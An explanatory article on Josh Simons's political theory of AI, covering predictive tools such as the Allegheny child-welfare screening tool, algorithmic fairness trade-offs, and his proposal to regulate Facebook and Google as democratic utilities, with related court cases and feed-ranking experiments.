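# Josh Simons on democracy and AI: his interviews, talks and articles

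## Who is Josh Simons, and where has he spoken about AI?

Josh Simons is a British political theorist and former Labour politician who writes about how democracies should govern artificial intelligence. He has worked on the question as a doctoral student at Harvard, as a paid researcher at Facebook and, more briefly, as a government minister in charge of digital identity. He sets out his views most fully in his book *Algorithms for the People* (Simons, 2023), and has also presented them to wider audiences in interviews and newspapers.

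Two public arguments about algorithms were already under way when Simons took up the subject. One concerned the software that police forces, courts, lenders and welfare offices use to predict what people will do. The reviewer of his book in Boston Review (2024) describes a "new common sense" that predictive systems repeat old biases and entrench inequality, often without the public knowing they are there, and points to the work of Safiya Noble, Cathy O'Neil, Virginia Eubanks and Ruha Benjamin. The other argument concerned Facebook and Google. It intensified after the 2016 American presidential election, and again in 2018, when the press revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Simons treats the two arguments as one. In his view, a risk score in a courtroom and the order of posts in a news feed rest on the same technology,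 and both hide choices that somebody made.

### Career

Simons, born in 1993, read social and political sciences at Cambridge and worked there as a research assistant to the economist Amartya Sen. In 2015 he joined the Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, and later that year became a policy adviser to Jeremy Corbyn, Labour's new leader. He says he left over the party's failure to deal with antisemitism. He then went on to do a doctorate in government at Harvard.

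Simons developed his ideas about AI during his doctorate. According to a biography from CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, his dissertation asks in what sense using statistics to make decisions is political, and what follows for how governments regulate machine learning. Simons looked for answers in equality and civil rights law, and in the law of monopolies and public utilities. A public utility is a private company with special public duties because people depend on its service. The book's two main proposals, one for institutions that use predictive systems and one for Facebook and Google, match these two bodies of law almost exactly.

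An earlier biographical note, the Bennett School's *Josh Simons*, summarises his core argument that machine learning requires choices, and that these "will shape the distribution of power over time". It also names India, the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom as the four democracies that formed his thinking.

During these years he held fellowships at two Harvard centres, one for ethics and one for internet research. He also sat on an Equality Task Force on AI at the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body. With the legal scholar Talia Gillis he wrote an academic article on EU data protection law, whose title ranks justification above explanation.

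From 2018 to 2022 he was also a visiting research scientist in the Responsible AI group at Facebook, now Meta. According to CRASSH, he helped put in place "processes and frameworks for building machine learning systems responsibly". *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution in Washington, called for regulation of Facebook and Google. A note at the end discloses that Simons was a paid consultant to Facebook at the time. Simons and Ghosh add that the company had no part in producing or reviewing the paper. There is little sign that the money softened the paper, whose subtitle says that Facebook's algorithmic infrastructure "must be regulated". The job probably matters more because it gave him a view of how engineers build these systems, which most political theorists lack.

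He then returned to politics, becoming director of Labour Together, a think tank close to Keir Starmer's leadership of the Labour Party, in 2022. In July 2024 he was elected Labour MP for Makerfield, in Greater Manchester. He became a junior minister in the Cabinet Office in September 2025 and also took on the digital ID brief at the department for science and technology in January 2026. He resigned from both posts on 28 February 2026, with effect from the next day, after reports that Labour Together under his direction had hired a firm to investigate journalists who had written about its donations. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards found "no basis" for advising that Simons had breached the Ministerial Code. Simons said the affair had become a distraction from the government's work.

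In May 2026 he gave up his seat so that Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, could return to Parliament. Burnham won the by-election in June and became prime minister in July. Graeme Cooke became head of policy at Downing Street, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Facebook posts claiming Simons had got the job were false (*Facebook posts wrong to claim former Makerfield MP is new head*, 2026). Journalists reported that Simons had decided to "take a breather" after the birth of his son. This was still the case in late September 2026, and no new post seems to have been reported since.

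### Machine learning, predictive tools and ranking algorithms

Simons mostly uses "AI" to mean systems that score people or sort content, rather than the chatbots that readers in 2026 are likely to think of. All the systems he lists in the summary of his book do one or the other. Readers need only a few terms to follow him.

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict new cases. A spam filter, for example, compares millions of emails that people have marked as junk with ordinary mail and finds which words, senders and links are more common in the junk. When a new email arrives, the filter estimates how likely it is to be junk and moves it to the spam folder if the estimate passes a certain level. Programmers don't have to write the rules for spotting junk, but they do have to decide what counts as junk, which old emails the filter learns from and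 where to set the level.

A predictive tool is a machine-learning system whose output, such as a risk score, guides a decision about a person or a piece of content. For example, a lender has records of which past borrowers repaid their loans and which defaulted. The software finds which facts about income, debts and earlier payments were associated with default, and gives each new applicant a score. An employee or another piece of software then uses the score to approve the loan, refuse it or raise the interest rate. Simons is mainly concerned with higher-stakes decisions: where police forces send officers, whom judges release on bail, and which children welfare agencies consider at risk of abuse.

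A ranking algorithm sets the order in which a user sees posts or search results. Someone who opens Facebook may have hundreds of new posts available but will read perhaps twenty. For each post, the system predicts how likely the user is to click on it, comment on it or share it. It then combines these predictions into one number and puts the posts with the highest numbers at the top. Such an algorithm is built from predictions, as a credit score is, which is why Simons can discuss bail hearings and news feeds in the same book. But a credit score affects one applicant at a time, while a ranking algorithm shapes what very large numbers of people read about their common affairs.

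### The book in brief

Simons published *Algorithms for the People*, adapted from his dissertation, with Princeton University Press in March 2023. He argues that prediction is political because people choose how to design and use predictive tools, and those choices shape how the tools affect everyone else. Engineers and managers make most of these choices, far from any parliament, but Simons argues that democracies should govern them. He therefore asks how to put democracy at the centre of the way societies govern AI, rather than the usual question of what technology is doing to democracy. His guiding value is political equality, which means that citizens stand as equals in shaping their common life and none dominates another. He proposes an AI Equality Act that would require institutions using predictive tools to take steps towards equality in advance. He also proposes making Facebook and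 Google "democratic utilities", a special kind of public utility in which citizens as well as regulators take part in governing the company.

He also thinks the usual literature on AI ethics is too narrow, because it leaves out large questions about how a democracy ought to work. Reviewers have given the two halves of the book different weight. Klikauer (2025), in *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*, treats Google and Facebook as the book's main examples, while the Boston Review piece opens with prediction in policing and finance.

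### Where he has spoken

The record of what Simons has told general audiences about AI is short, and its two main interviews both come from before the book.

Simons's public work on these questions begins in 2020. CRASSH lists an article of his titled "Why the UK government's approach to coronavirus modelling is dangerous", without a venue or a date, though the subject points to that year. The article is more about statistical modelling than AI, but like his dissertation, it deals with what happens when officials rely on numbers to make political decisions. His Brookings paper with Dipayan Ghosh, a former adviser to both the Obama White House and Facebook, followed in August and led directly to the first interview.

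That interview was with the Columbia Journalism Review, an American magazine about the press, read mostly by journalists and people who follow the news business. Its chief digital writer, Mathew Ingram, spoke with Simons and Ghosh on Galley, the magazine's online discussion platform. He then wrote up the conversation for the daily newsletter as *Can we make Facebook and Google "democratic utilities"?* (CJR, 2020), dated 1 October, a month before the US presidential election. They discussed whether Facebook's and Google's algorithms had become part of the infrastructure of public debate, and whether governments should regulate them accordingly.

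The article contains only about three sentences in Simons's own words, on the power that comes with infrastructure and on the precedent of railways and oil trusts. The argument that Facebook is a monopoly, with market shares above 50 percent and in places as high as 90 percent, is Ghosh's, not Simons's. Ingram also introduces Simons as a former policy adviser at Facebook, but the disclosure two months earlier describes him as a current consultant on a research team. Unless he had left and later returned, Facebook was still paying him when he gave the interview.

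The second interview is *Is Facebook (and Google) a Public Utility?*, an episode of the podcast The Anti-Dystopians, with its host, Alina Utrata. The listing has no date, but the episode most likely came out between late February and early May 2021. The show notes link to a Guardian story of 22 February 2021 and describe Simons as a Labour candidate for local office. He stood for Bury council in the May 2021 elections and came second to the Conservative.

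This episode covered more than the magazine interview. Utrata and Simons discussed what machine learning is and why it is always political, whether Google and Facebook should be democratic utilities, and whether taming the technology industry requires rethinking what corporations are for. It is the only interview known to cover both halves of his later book. Its reading list includes a link on the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, whereas the Columbia Journalism Review piece focused on American law. Utrata's audience is critical of Silicon Valley. Simons, who wants to keep these services and govern them, is moderate compared with a later guest, Dan McQuillan, who argued for abolishing AI altogether. The show notes list only the topics and don't record his wording, but the episode has a transcript.

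On 3 September 2021 Harvard's ethics centre announced an article by Simons in the Guardian, under a headline that leaves out its subject.

Authors usually give talks and interviews in the months after publication, but recordings and transcripts of Simons's book launches or podcasts from 2023 and 2024 are hard to find. He was running Labour Together for most of that time and fighting an election at the end of it, which may be part of the reason. As a result, the source for several of his best-known ideas, including the AI Equality Act, is the book rather than anything he can be shown to have said to a general audience.

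As a politician, he has appeared in newspapers on related subjects. In October 2024, three months after he entered Parliament, the Guardian's Kiran Stacey reported his view that Westminster's reliance on Elon Musk's platform X was "totally wrong". His complaint concerns the digital public sphere, the online places where citizens get information and argue about common affairs, and extends his earlier concern about Facebook and Google to X. In March 2026, a few weeks after he left the government, Rachel Sylvester of the Observer published a report on Meta and harm to children. Simons has said that while he worked at Meta he repeatedly warned its leaders that its technology could be addictive for children. This is his own account, and he had by then spent years criticising the company. It concerns product design more than democratic theory.

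## Why does Simons say that machine learning is political?

Anyone who builds a predictive tool has to decide what it should predict, which records it should learn from, which facts about people it may use, and how high a score must be to trigger action. Simons argues that each of these decisions shifts benefits and burdens between groups of people. If no version of the tool is neutral between the groups, its designers are settling a political question, and they owe the public a justification.

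The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", that technologies can be political. *A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) starts from Winner's position. Simons wrote this discussion paper with Eli Frankel, then an undergraduate fellow at Harvard, and adapted it from his forthcoming book. The paper uses a single example throughout, an imaginary social media company that sells advertising.

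### One design choice at a time

The company wants to show people ads that interest them, so its engineers build a system that predicts which ads each user will click. Clicks are a sensible outcome for an advertising business to predict, but the engineers could have chosen another, such as whether a user would apply for the advertised job or how much the job would pay.

The system's data comes from past clicks. On this imaginary site, women click more often on ads for short-term service or administrative work, while men click more on ads for longer-term blue-collar jobs, which pay better on average. The company didn't create this pattern, but its system learns it and shows women the lower-paid jobs. The system then learns from the new clicks too, which reinforces the gap unless somebody intervenes.

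Deleting gender from the variables, the obvious remedy, does little because other facts about a user tend to go along with gender, and the system can find the same pattern through them. In Simons and Frankel's example, the most effective way to narrow the gap is to give the model each user's gender. The company's lawyers then object that American anti-discrimination law forbids using gender to decide who sees which ad.

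The lawyers' objection reflects a conflict between two ideas of what discrimination law is for. On the "anti-classification" view, race and gender are irrelevant to who should get a job or a loan, so decision-makers must not use them. On the "anti-subordination" view, the law exists to stop some groups from dominating others, so decisions should be judged by their effect on relations of power. A shop sign that bans Black customers violates both principles. A literacy requirement for a job is a harder case, because the first view is concerned with whether the employer is using literacy as a cover for race, and the second with how the requirement affects people. In the job-ads case, the two views require opposite designs.

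A model that ignores gender passes on the old inequality, and a model that uses gender treats men and women differently. *Joshua Simons*, New America's profile from his 2019 fellowship at the Washington think tank, says that "formal blindness and technical impartiality" often obscure the political character of machine learning. Simons and Frankel write that there may be no neutral option in "some, if not all cases", so their argument would still hold if a few tools turned out to be harmless.

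Tools that flag people for a penalty or an investigation usually need a threshold score, unlike the site in the job-ads example, which shows each user the ads with the best scores. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more people by mistake, and raising it does the reverse. The two kinds of error harm different people, and an engineer can't work out from the data how to weigh one against the other.

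Simons and Frankel draw on Aristotle to argue that because someone must choose, the public is owed a justification. Aristotle held that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases differently, but no one can apply this principle without deciding which similarities matter. In a democracy, they argue, citizens never settle that question for good and keep debating it in public. An engineer who decides whether a model may use gender has answered one of the questions that citizens debate, usually without telling them.

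### Winners and losers, or equal citizens

Simons puts the point more simply for general audiences. A profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes choices "from which some win and some lose". While he was an MP, Simons wrote *How AI could transform Wigan* for the New Statesman with David Molyneux, then the leader of Wigan Council. The article calls AI a tool for using data to achieve things people care about, and adds, "What those things are is up to us." It most likely dates from the first half of 2025, since it discusses the AI Growth Zones that the government announced that January and looks ahead to a summer launch.

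The simple version of the argument is too broad, because if shifting benefits and burdens were enough to make a decision political, almost every business decision would qualify. A baker who raises prices also leaves some people better off and others worse off, but few people think the baker owes the public an explanation.

Simons uses the idea of political equality, in the book and in the paper with Frankel, to limit what he would regulate. He and Frankel ask whether a system affects people's ability to take part in public life as equals. In the job-ads example, women who see worse ads earn less and may have poorer access to healthcare. If such burdens pile up in one city, the people who carry them may vote less and spend less time on politics, and local decisions then go against them. Simons and Frankel suppose these last steps and offer no measurements of them, but the reasoning explains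 why they would regulate job ads and leave many other things alone. They contrast job ads with wedding cakes. A baker who refuses to serve gay couples may do a serious wrong, they write, but one that doesn't obviously threaten political equality.

The same test applies to public and private institutions, and determines how heavy their duties are. A mortgage lender, or a website that matches people with homes, would have heavier duties than a site that recommends furniture, because housing is close to what people need to function as citizens. The test also covers disadvantages other than those of race and gender. Simons and Frankel call geography "a neglected category of disadvantage", and think a system that affects access to housing might legitimately treat people from poor neighbourhoods differently. Under this test, a history of disadvantage justifies measures on behalf of women but not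 on behalf of men.

None of this gives an engineer a rule to follow, and Simons accepts that. He writes in the book, as quoted by Boston Review, that political equality is "political all the way down".

### Equal error rates, unequal reliability

A calculation shows why better engineering doesn't remove the choice. The example is not Simons's own, and its numbers are made up. Suppose a county uses a tool to flag children who may be at risk of abuse, and the county serves two groups of 1,000 families with one child each. In the first group 200 children are at risk, and in the second 100 are. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the children at risk and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

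| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Children at risk | 200 | 100 |
| Children at risk whom the tool flags | 160 | 80 |
| Children at risk whom it misses | 40 | 20 |
| Other children | 800 | 900 |
| Other children whom it wrongly flags | 80 | 90 |
| All flags | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 47% |

The tool is fair by one standard, since a family's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on its group. But a flag is right two times out of three in the first group and less than half the time in the second, which makes the tool unfair by another standard.

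The cause is the difference between the groups. If *p* is the share of children at risk, *c* the share of those whom the tool catches and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{cp}{cp+f(1-p)}$$

If *c* and *f* are the same for both groups, the group with the lower *p* always has a lower result, unless *f* is zero, meaning the tool never raises a false alarm.

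Suppose the county wants flags to be equally reliable for both groups. To reach 67% in the second group and still catch 80 children, the tool could wrongly flag only 40 of the other 900, or 4.4%. An innocent family in the first group would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. This assumes the tool has become more accurate for the second group. If the county only raised the threshold for that group, it would reduce false alarms but also miss more children.

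Social workers who have to act on flags have reason to want them to mean the same thing everywhere, while innocent parents have reason to want the same protection from error as other innocent parents. The county can't fully satisfy both, and the arithmetic doesn't settle who should decide between them. Simons has to answer that question with his argument about democracy.

The computer scientist Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that we can learn much from such calculations. He argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that we have to look at the organisations using them. In the example, a great deal depends on whether a flag leads to an offer of childcare or a visit from an investigator. His warning about error rates is fair, but it hardly counts against Simons,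 who also wants to judge a tool by the institution that uses it.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In his book, Simons uses a real case from child welfare, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the tool in August 2016. Simons draws on the work of the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose 2018 book *Automating Inequality* is also on the reading list for his podcast interview.

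When somebody calls the county to report that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation, or to screen it out. The screener enters details of the case into the county's computer system. The tool combines them with the county's existing records on the people involved, such as earlier contact with child welfare services or time in the county jail, and produces a Family Screening Score from 1 to 20.

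The system uses two thresholds to turn the score into a recommendation. It marks a report as a "mandatory screen-in" if the score is above the higher threshold, and the default is to screen the report out if the score is below the lower one. Staff can override the score in either direction, but the county documents and reviews their overrides, so accepting the score is less trouble than overriding it.

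All four design choices appear here, and the choice of outcome may matter most. The county has no reliable record of which children suffer abuse, so the designers needed a stand-in. According to CUNY Graduate Center's *Automating Inequality*, a set of course notes on Eubanks's book, they used two: whether someone in the community reported the child again, and whether the authorities placed the child outside the home. Both record what other people did about a family. If neighbours or teachers report poor families more readily than rich ones, the tool will rate poor families as more dangerous. Unlike in the made-up example above, where the figures of 200 and 100 were given, nobody knows the true numbers in Allegheny County, and part of any difference between groups may come from who gets reported.

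### Was the old system any better?

Lily Hu, the philosopher who reviewed the book for Boston Review, agrees that machine learning is political but thinks Simons misjudges the decision-making it replaces. Simons writes that machine learning raises the stakes because it makes decisions about millions of people at great speed. Hu doubts that this is true of Allegheny County, where decisions about whose children to investigate were just as grave when staff made them without software, and fell on the same disproportionately poor and nonwhite families. In her view, the software "does not raise but rather reveals" what was already at stake.

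She also objects to a thought experiment in the book, in which the tool displaces an empathetic caseworker who knows the local context and the history of racism in American welfare, because real caseworkers have bad days, low pay and unconscious biases. Hu cites the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who calls the child welfare system "benevolent terror" and describes investigators who search family homes alongside police, rarely with a warrant. Hu suggests that if Simons had imagined one of those investigators, he might have seen some benefit in limiting their discretion. She considers keeping the old system as political a choice as buying a new one.

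Hu seems to be right about the caseworker, and the mistake matters because it conflicts with Simons's own thesis. If every way of making these decisions favours somebody, so does leaving them to a kind and well-read official. The book's summary has the same leaning, since it presents it as a loss that predictive tools narrow the room for "judgment, empathy, and creativity".

Still, his writings contain material for a reply. Simons and Frankel don't assume that human decisions are fair. They say that people could overlook the conflict between the two ideas of discrimination because it lay "buried within the opacity of the human mind". Building a model exposes the conflict, because somebody has to write down what it predicts and which variables it uses. The book, as Hu quotes it, makes a similar point about machine learning exposing hidden disagreements, and elsewhere allows that democratic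 control could ensure that tools "empower experienced staff". Simons could also say that scale matters beyond the number of calls, because one prejudiced screener affects only the calls that screener takes, while a badly chosen threshold affects every call in the county.

Simons's own claim that predictive tools hide political judgements behind a "veil of scientific authority" weakens this reply. A choice can be written down and still be hidden if only specialists can read it. In that case, writing it down makes the decision more open only if someone makes the county explain itself, which is one purpose of the AI Equality Act that Simons proposes.

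Research on the AFST partly supports each of them. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed the staff who made them. If the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between its screen-in rates for Black and white children would have been 20%, but with staff making the final decision it was 9%. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and corrected for things the tool couldn't take into account, which is close to what Simons values in human judgement.

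For a time, a technical fault made the AFST miscalculate some of its inputs and show screeners wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is evidence against the fear, which Hu attributes to Eubanks, that the software would end up training the staff.

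Both studies compare people using the tool with the tool itself. Hu asks how the tool compares with the system before it, and the evidence on that question tends to support her view. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in an evaluation for the county, compared decisions before and after the AFST was introduced. They found that screeners became somewhat better at identifying children who needed further help, and that the gap between Black and white children in the rate of opened cases narrowed. But they judged screening decisions largely by what the agency did next, so the evaluation can't show that children were safer. This evidence suggests that the tool and the staff corrected each other's mistakes to some extent, a possibility that Simons's thought experiment doesn't include.

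### Generative and advanced AI

Simons has said little in public about generative AI, which produces text or images. In the New Statesman article, Simons and Molyneux write that Wigan's future is not about building large language models. They would rather see its factories, such as the Heinz plant that makes three million tins of beans a day, learn from the data they already produce. This judgement is more about Wigan's economy than about the technology. They also call AI "neither a silver bullet nor a destructive disaster", but don't say which disasters they mean.

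As a minister, some time between September 2025 and February 2026, Simons told the Commons that data would matter even more in "the future age of artificial intelligence". He was defending the government's digital ID scheme and, according to TheyWorkForYou, a website that publishes parliamentary debates, recalled the saying "garbage in, garbage out" from his time working in AI. No public statement by Simons has been found on the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety or on the risk of losing control over advanced AI.

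## Why does Simons think Facebook and Google have too much power?

Simons objects more to the public's lack of control over Facebook and Google than to anything the companies have done with their power. Nobody elects the people who decide how the companies rank posts and search results, whereas voters in Allegheny County can vote out the officials responsible for its screening tool, which reaches far fewer people. Simons and Dipayan Ghosh made this argument in their 2020 Brookings paper, and he discussed parts of it in his two interviews.

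### From ranking to power

The argument begins with the number of pages Google has to rank, which was almost 24 billion when one of the two authors searched for "home". The order matters because people seldom look far down a list. Simons and Ghosh cite estimates that 95% of search traffic goes to the first page of results and a third to the first result. Political advertising is similar in that a campaign pays for an ad, but the platform's predictions largely determine who sees it.

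Simons and Ghosh next argue that readers and news websites depend on the two companies. By the paper's figures, half of Americans got news from Facebook. Google's search results supplied just over half of the outside traffic to news websites, and Facebook supplied another 27%. They also write that "by one measure" over 70% of all internet traffic goes through sites owned by the two companies. Their argument doesn't need this figure, which is much weaker than the others. In a note, they trace it to a blogger's analysis of a single analytics firm's network and cite a rebuttal.

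The last step in the argument is that Facebook and Google set their own standards. A newspaper editor also decides what goes on the front page, but professional standards and the law guide that decision. The companies set their standards mostly when they design their systems. People screen only a tiny fraction of posts, and Facebook's Oversight Board could review only what human moderators removed, so Simons and Ghosh thought the Board would affect very little of what the company does.

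Simons and Ghosh's main example is a post by Donald Trump in May 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which warned that looting would lead to shooting. Twitter hid the post for glorifying violence, and Facebook left it up. Simons and Ghosh were more troubled by Facebook's power to impose its decision on everyone than by the question most people argued about, which company had decided correctly. They call such control "objectionable on its own", whatever the company does with it.

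Simons told CJR that control of this infrastructure concentrates "not only economic power, but social and political power too". In the listing for The Anti-Dystopians, Facebook and Google are likewise called "critical information infrastructure". Simons disclosed pay from Facebook, and Google, Facebook and Twitter all gave general funding to Brookings, which published his paper with Ghosh.

### What counts as infrastructural power

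A company has infrastructural power when others depend on what it runs and it sets the terms of their shared life. The paper draws on the American legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, who describes Google, Facebook and Amazon as the core infrastructure of the modern economy and public sphere. P2P Foundation's *Technological Power in the Networked Age* explains one form of this power, gatekeeping. Most people enter the internet through Google's search page or YouTube's suggestions, even though Google doesn't own the internet. Publishers fear that a change to the algorithm could ruin them, and readers can't easily tell what they aren't being shown.

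A company can be large without having infrastructural power. One that made most of a country's breakfast cereal would be rich, but its customers could eat something else, and it would have no say in how they dealt with one another. Facebook would have infrastructural power in a town whose residents use a Facebook group to hear about school closures and argue about a new bypass. A family that leaves the group loses touch with the neighbours who stay, and Facebook decides which posts those neighbours see first. Facebook would lose this power if the town could easily move elsewhere, or if somebody else set the rules for ranking.

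Simons and Ghosh use *Munn v. Illinois* to decide which companies the public may regulate in this way. In that 1877 case, the US Supreme Court let Illinois regulate what grain warehouses charged, reasoning that such businesses were "affected with a public interest". Simons and Ghosh apply the phrase to any company whose private power shapes the terms of citizens' common life.

They overstate some of their legal history. They quote Justice John Marshall Harlan as part of a line of rulings that upheld regulation, but his 1883 opinion, which extended the *Munn* reasoning to places of public amusement, was a dissent, and the Court struck down the civil rights law at issue. They also write that the Court has described the two companies' "algorithmic infrastructure" as a modern public square. The case they cite, *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), concerned a state law that kept registered sex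 offenders off social media, and the Court's opinion doesn't discuss ranking. Neither error undermines the argument, which is about what democracy requires rather than what American judges have already accepted.

### Why competition law isn't enough

Simons and Ghosh think antitrust, the American term for competition law, can't fully address the power of Facebook and Google. Their reason is roughly that if a court split Facebook into two companies, each would still choose its own ranking rules, and its users would still have no say in them. Antitrust is meant to protect competition, while many of the worries about these companies concern discrimination, privacy and control of public debate. It is also hard to apply to algorithms. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated Google in the years up to 2013, the company could defend almost any suspicious change as an attempt to improve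 its search results.

Simons and Ghosh want antitrust strengthened, and call the choice between it and public utility regulation a false one. *From private bads to public goods*, a paper published the same year by Rahman and the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout, also treats the two as complements, but includes Amazon. Simons and Ghosh limit their argument to Facebook and Google, the two companies that organize news and political argument.

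The paper takes no firm position on whether Facebook and Google are natural monopolies, meaning businesses whose markets tend towards a single supplier because each new user makes the service more valuable or cheaper to run. The monopoly argument in the CJR interview was Ghosh's, so a court ruling that Facebook is not a monopoly would weaken his case more than Simons's.

Simons and Ghosh don't make a comparable argument about privacy law, but it is easy to make one. Privacy law limits what a company may know about its users. If Facebook knew much less about them, it would still have to rank their posts, and it would still choose the rule for ranking them.

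### Elon Musk's X and children on Instagram

In October 2024, Simons applied the same argument to a third company, X, when he complained to the Guardian about Westminster's reliance on it. X has far fewer British users than Facebook, but politicians and journalists used it to make announcements and follow each other's, and its owner could change how it ranked posts whenever he liked.

Other Labour MPs have complained about X on different grounds. In September 2025 Musk spoke by video to a London rally organised by the far-right campaigner Tommy Robinson and called for the dissolution of Parliament. PoliticsHome's *Senior Labour MPs Demand Crackdown on X* reports that MPs then urged the government to act against hate speech, misinformation and violent rhetoric on the site. Better moderation might satisfy them, but it wouldn't address the objection that one man controls the site.

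Since leaving the government, Simons has made a different kind of complaint about Meta, Facebook's parent company. City AM's *Social media bosses not serious about safety, says MP* covers an interview he gave to the BBC podcast Newscast in March 2026, the same month the Observer reported his warnings to Meta about children. He said he had quit Meta because it didn't follow his team's recommendations, and concluded that its leaders "weren't serious". He said that a company that builds AI systems to maximise clicks, likes and angry faces is "designing AI to addict people".

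He had testified in a lawsuit against the company, so he was speaking as a witness for one side as well as a former insider. The Brookings paper says that the company tunes its ranking to keep people engaged, but it makes no argument about addiction or children.

In the case in which Simons testified, an American jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said that childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. Amnesty International notes that both companies said they would appeal. MadeForMums' *Meta ordered to pay $375m over Instagram child safety failings* reports that a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken a consumer law by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. According to PBS, those jurors had to consider particular statements by Mark Zuckerberg and other executives. The Associated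 Press journalist Morgan Lee (2026) reported in *'That's not what we're trying to do'* that Zuckerberg rejected the claim that the apps are addictive.

OECD's *Meta Fined Nearly $1 Billion for AI-Driven Harm to Children* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records an August 2026 ruling that blamed Meta's recommendation systems among other things. Four states then took the company to trial in a federal court in Oakland, where a witness, Arturo Béjar, testified that Meta put profit before safety (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that its platforms harm children, according to *Meta Settlement*, a press release from the Liberal Democrats, a British party. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) lists the safeguards Meta accepted for teenagers, including time limits and a "school mode".

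The verdicts fit what Simons says about systems built to maximise engagement, but they don't establish whom he warned at Meta, or when. They also have little bearing on his argument about democracy, because a company such as a cigarette maker can addict its customers without having any power over public debate.

### Does ranking change what people think?

Simons and Ghosh write that ranking shapes how citizens understand the world and make collective decisions. Nobody had tested this in a large experiment on Facebook itself when their paper came out, but academics working with Meta ran several a few weeks later, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with the newest posts first. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not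 polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) kept the ranking but showed users less from people and pages that shared their politics.

Later researchers studied X without the company's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) paid users either to switch between the ranked and chronological feeds or to keep the one they had.

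| Experiment | Platform and year | Users | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 23,391 and 21,373 | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party |
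| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Ranking switched on: about 5 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities first. Switched off: no comparable effect |

The Facebook results are less damaging to Simons than they first appear. The chronological feed changed what people saw a good deal, with more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, and they spent less time on the site, though their attitudes did not change. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual.

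The asymmetry on X suggests another reason for the null result. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists it had shown them, and kept following them after it was turned off. If Facebook works at all like this, an experiment that turned off ranking for three months, for people who had used it for years, would miss most of its influence. This is a guess, since nobody has run the reverse experiment on Facebook.

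The effects on X are still modest. Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of two points out of 100, which they compare to about how much Americans' feelings towards the other party cooled in three years, but they measured it right after a short treatment. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in party identification or in hostility between parties.

Evidence on search is thinner. Epstein and Robertson, in *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), gave 4,556 undecided voters search results that favoured one candidate, which shifted their preferences by 20% or more. But many of these voters were Americans reading about an Australian election, and people who know the candidates are probably harder to influence.

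None of these experiments can measure what happens when politicians adapt to an algorithm. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked Facebook documents that a Polish party had gone from 50% negative posts to 80% after the company changed its ranking in 2018. This was the party's own estimate, relayed by Facebook staff. If the estimate is right, the change reached everyone who saw the party's posts, however their feeds were ordered, so a study that alters one user's feed at a time would not detect it. Such a change is also closer to what Simons means by setting the terms of common life than a shift in one voter's opinions is.

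The reading list for his podcast interview includes *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* by the activist Cory Doctorow, which argues that people overestimate the companies' powers of persuasion and underestimate their monopolies. Simons could accept that they are less persuasive than people think and keep most of his argument, but it would be weaker if users now had alternatives to these companies.

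### Can people still avoid Facebook and Google?

American courts have mostly confirmed the dominance that the paper assumed Google had. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google, which handled about 90% of US searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and ordered it to share some data with competitors, but didn't make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found in April 2025 that Google had also illegally monopolised parts of the technology that places ads on websites. Many news publishers depend on this technology.

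Meta won its case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that the company currently held a monopoly in social networking, because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. The FTC appealed in January 2026. When researchers paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram, much of the time those people freed up went to TikTok and YouTube. That suggests people don't depend on Facebook for entertainment, though it is weaker evidence about the town with the bypass.

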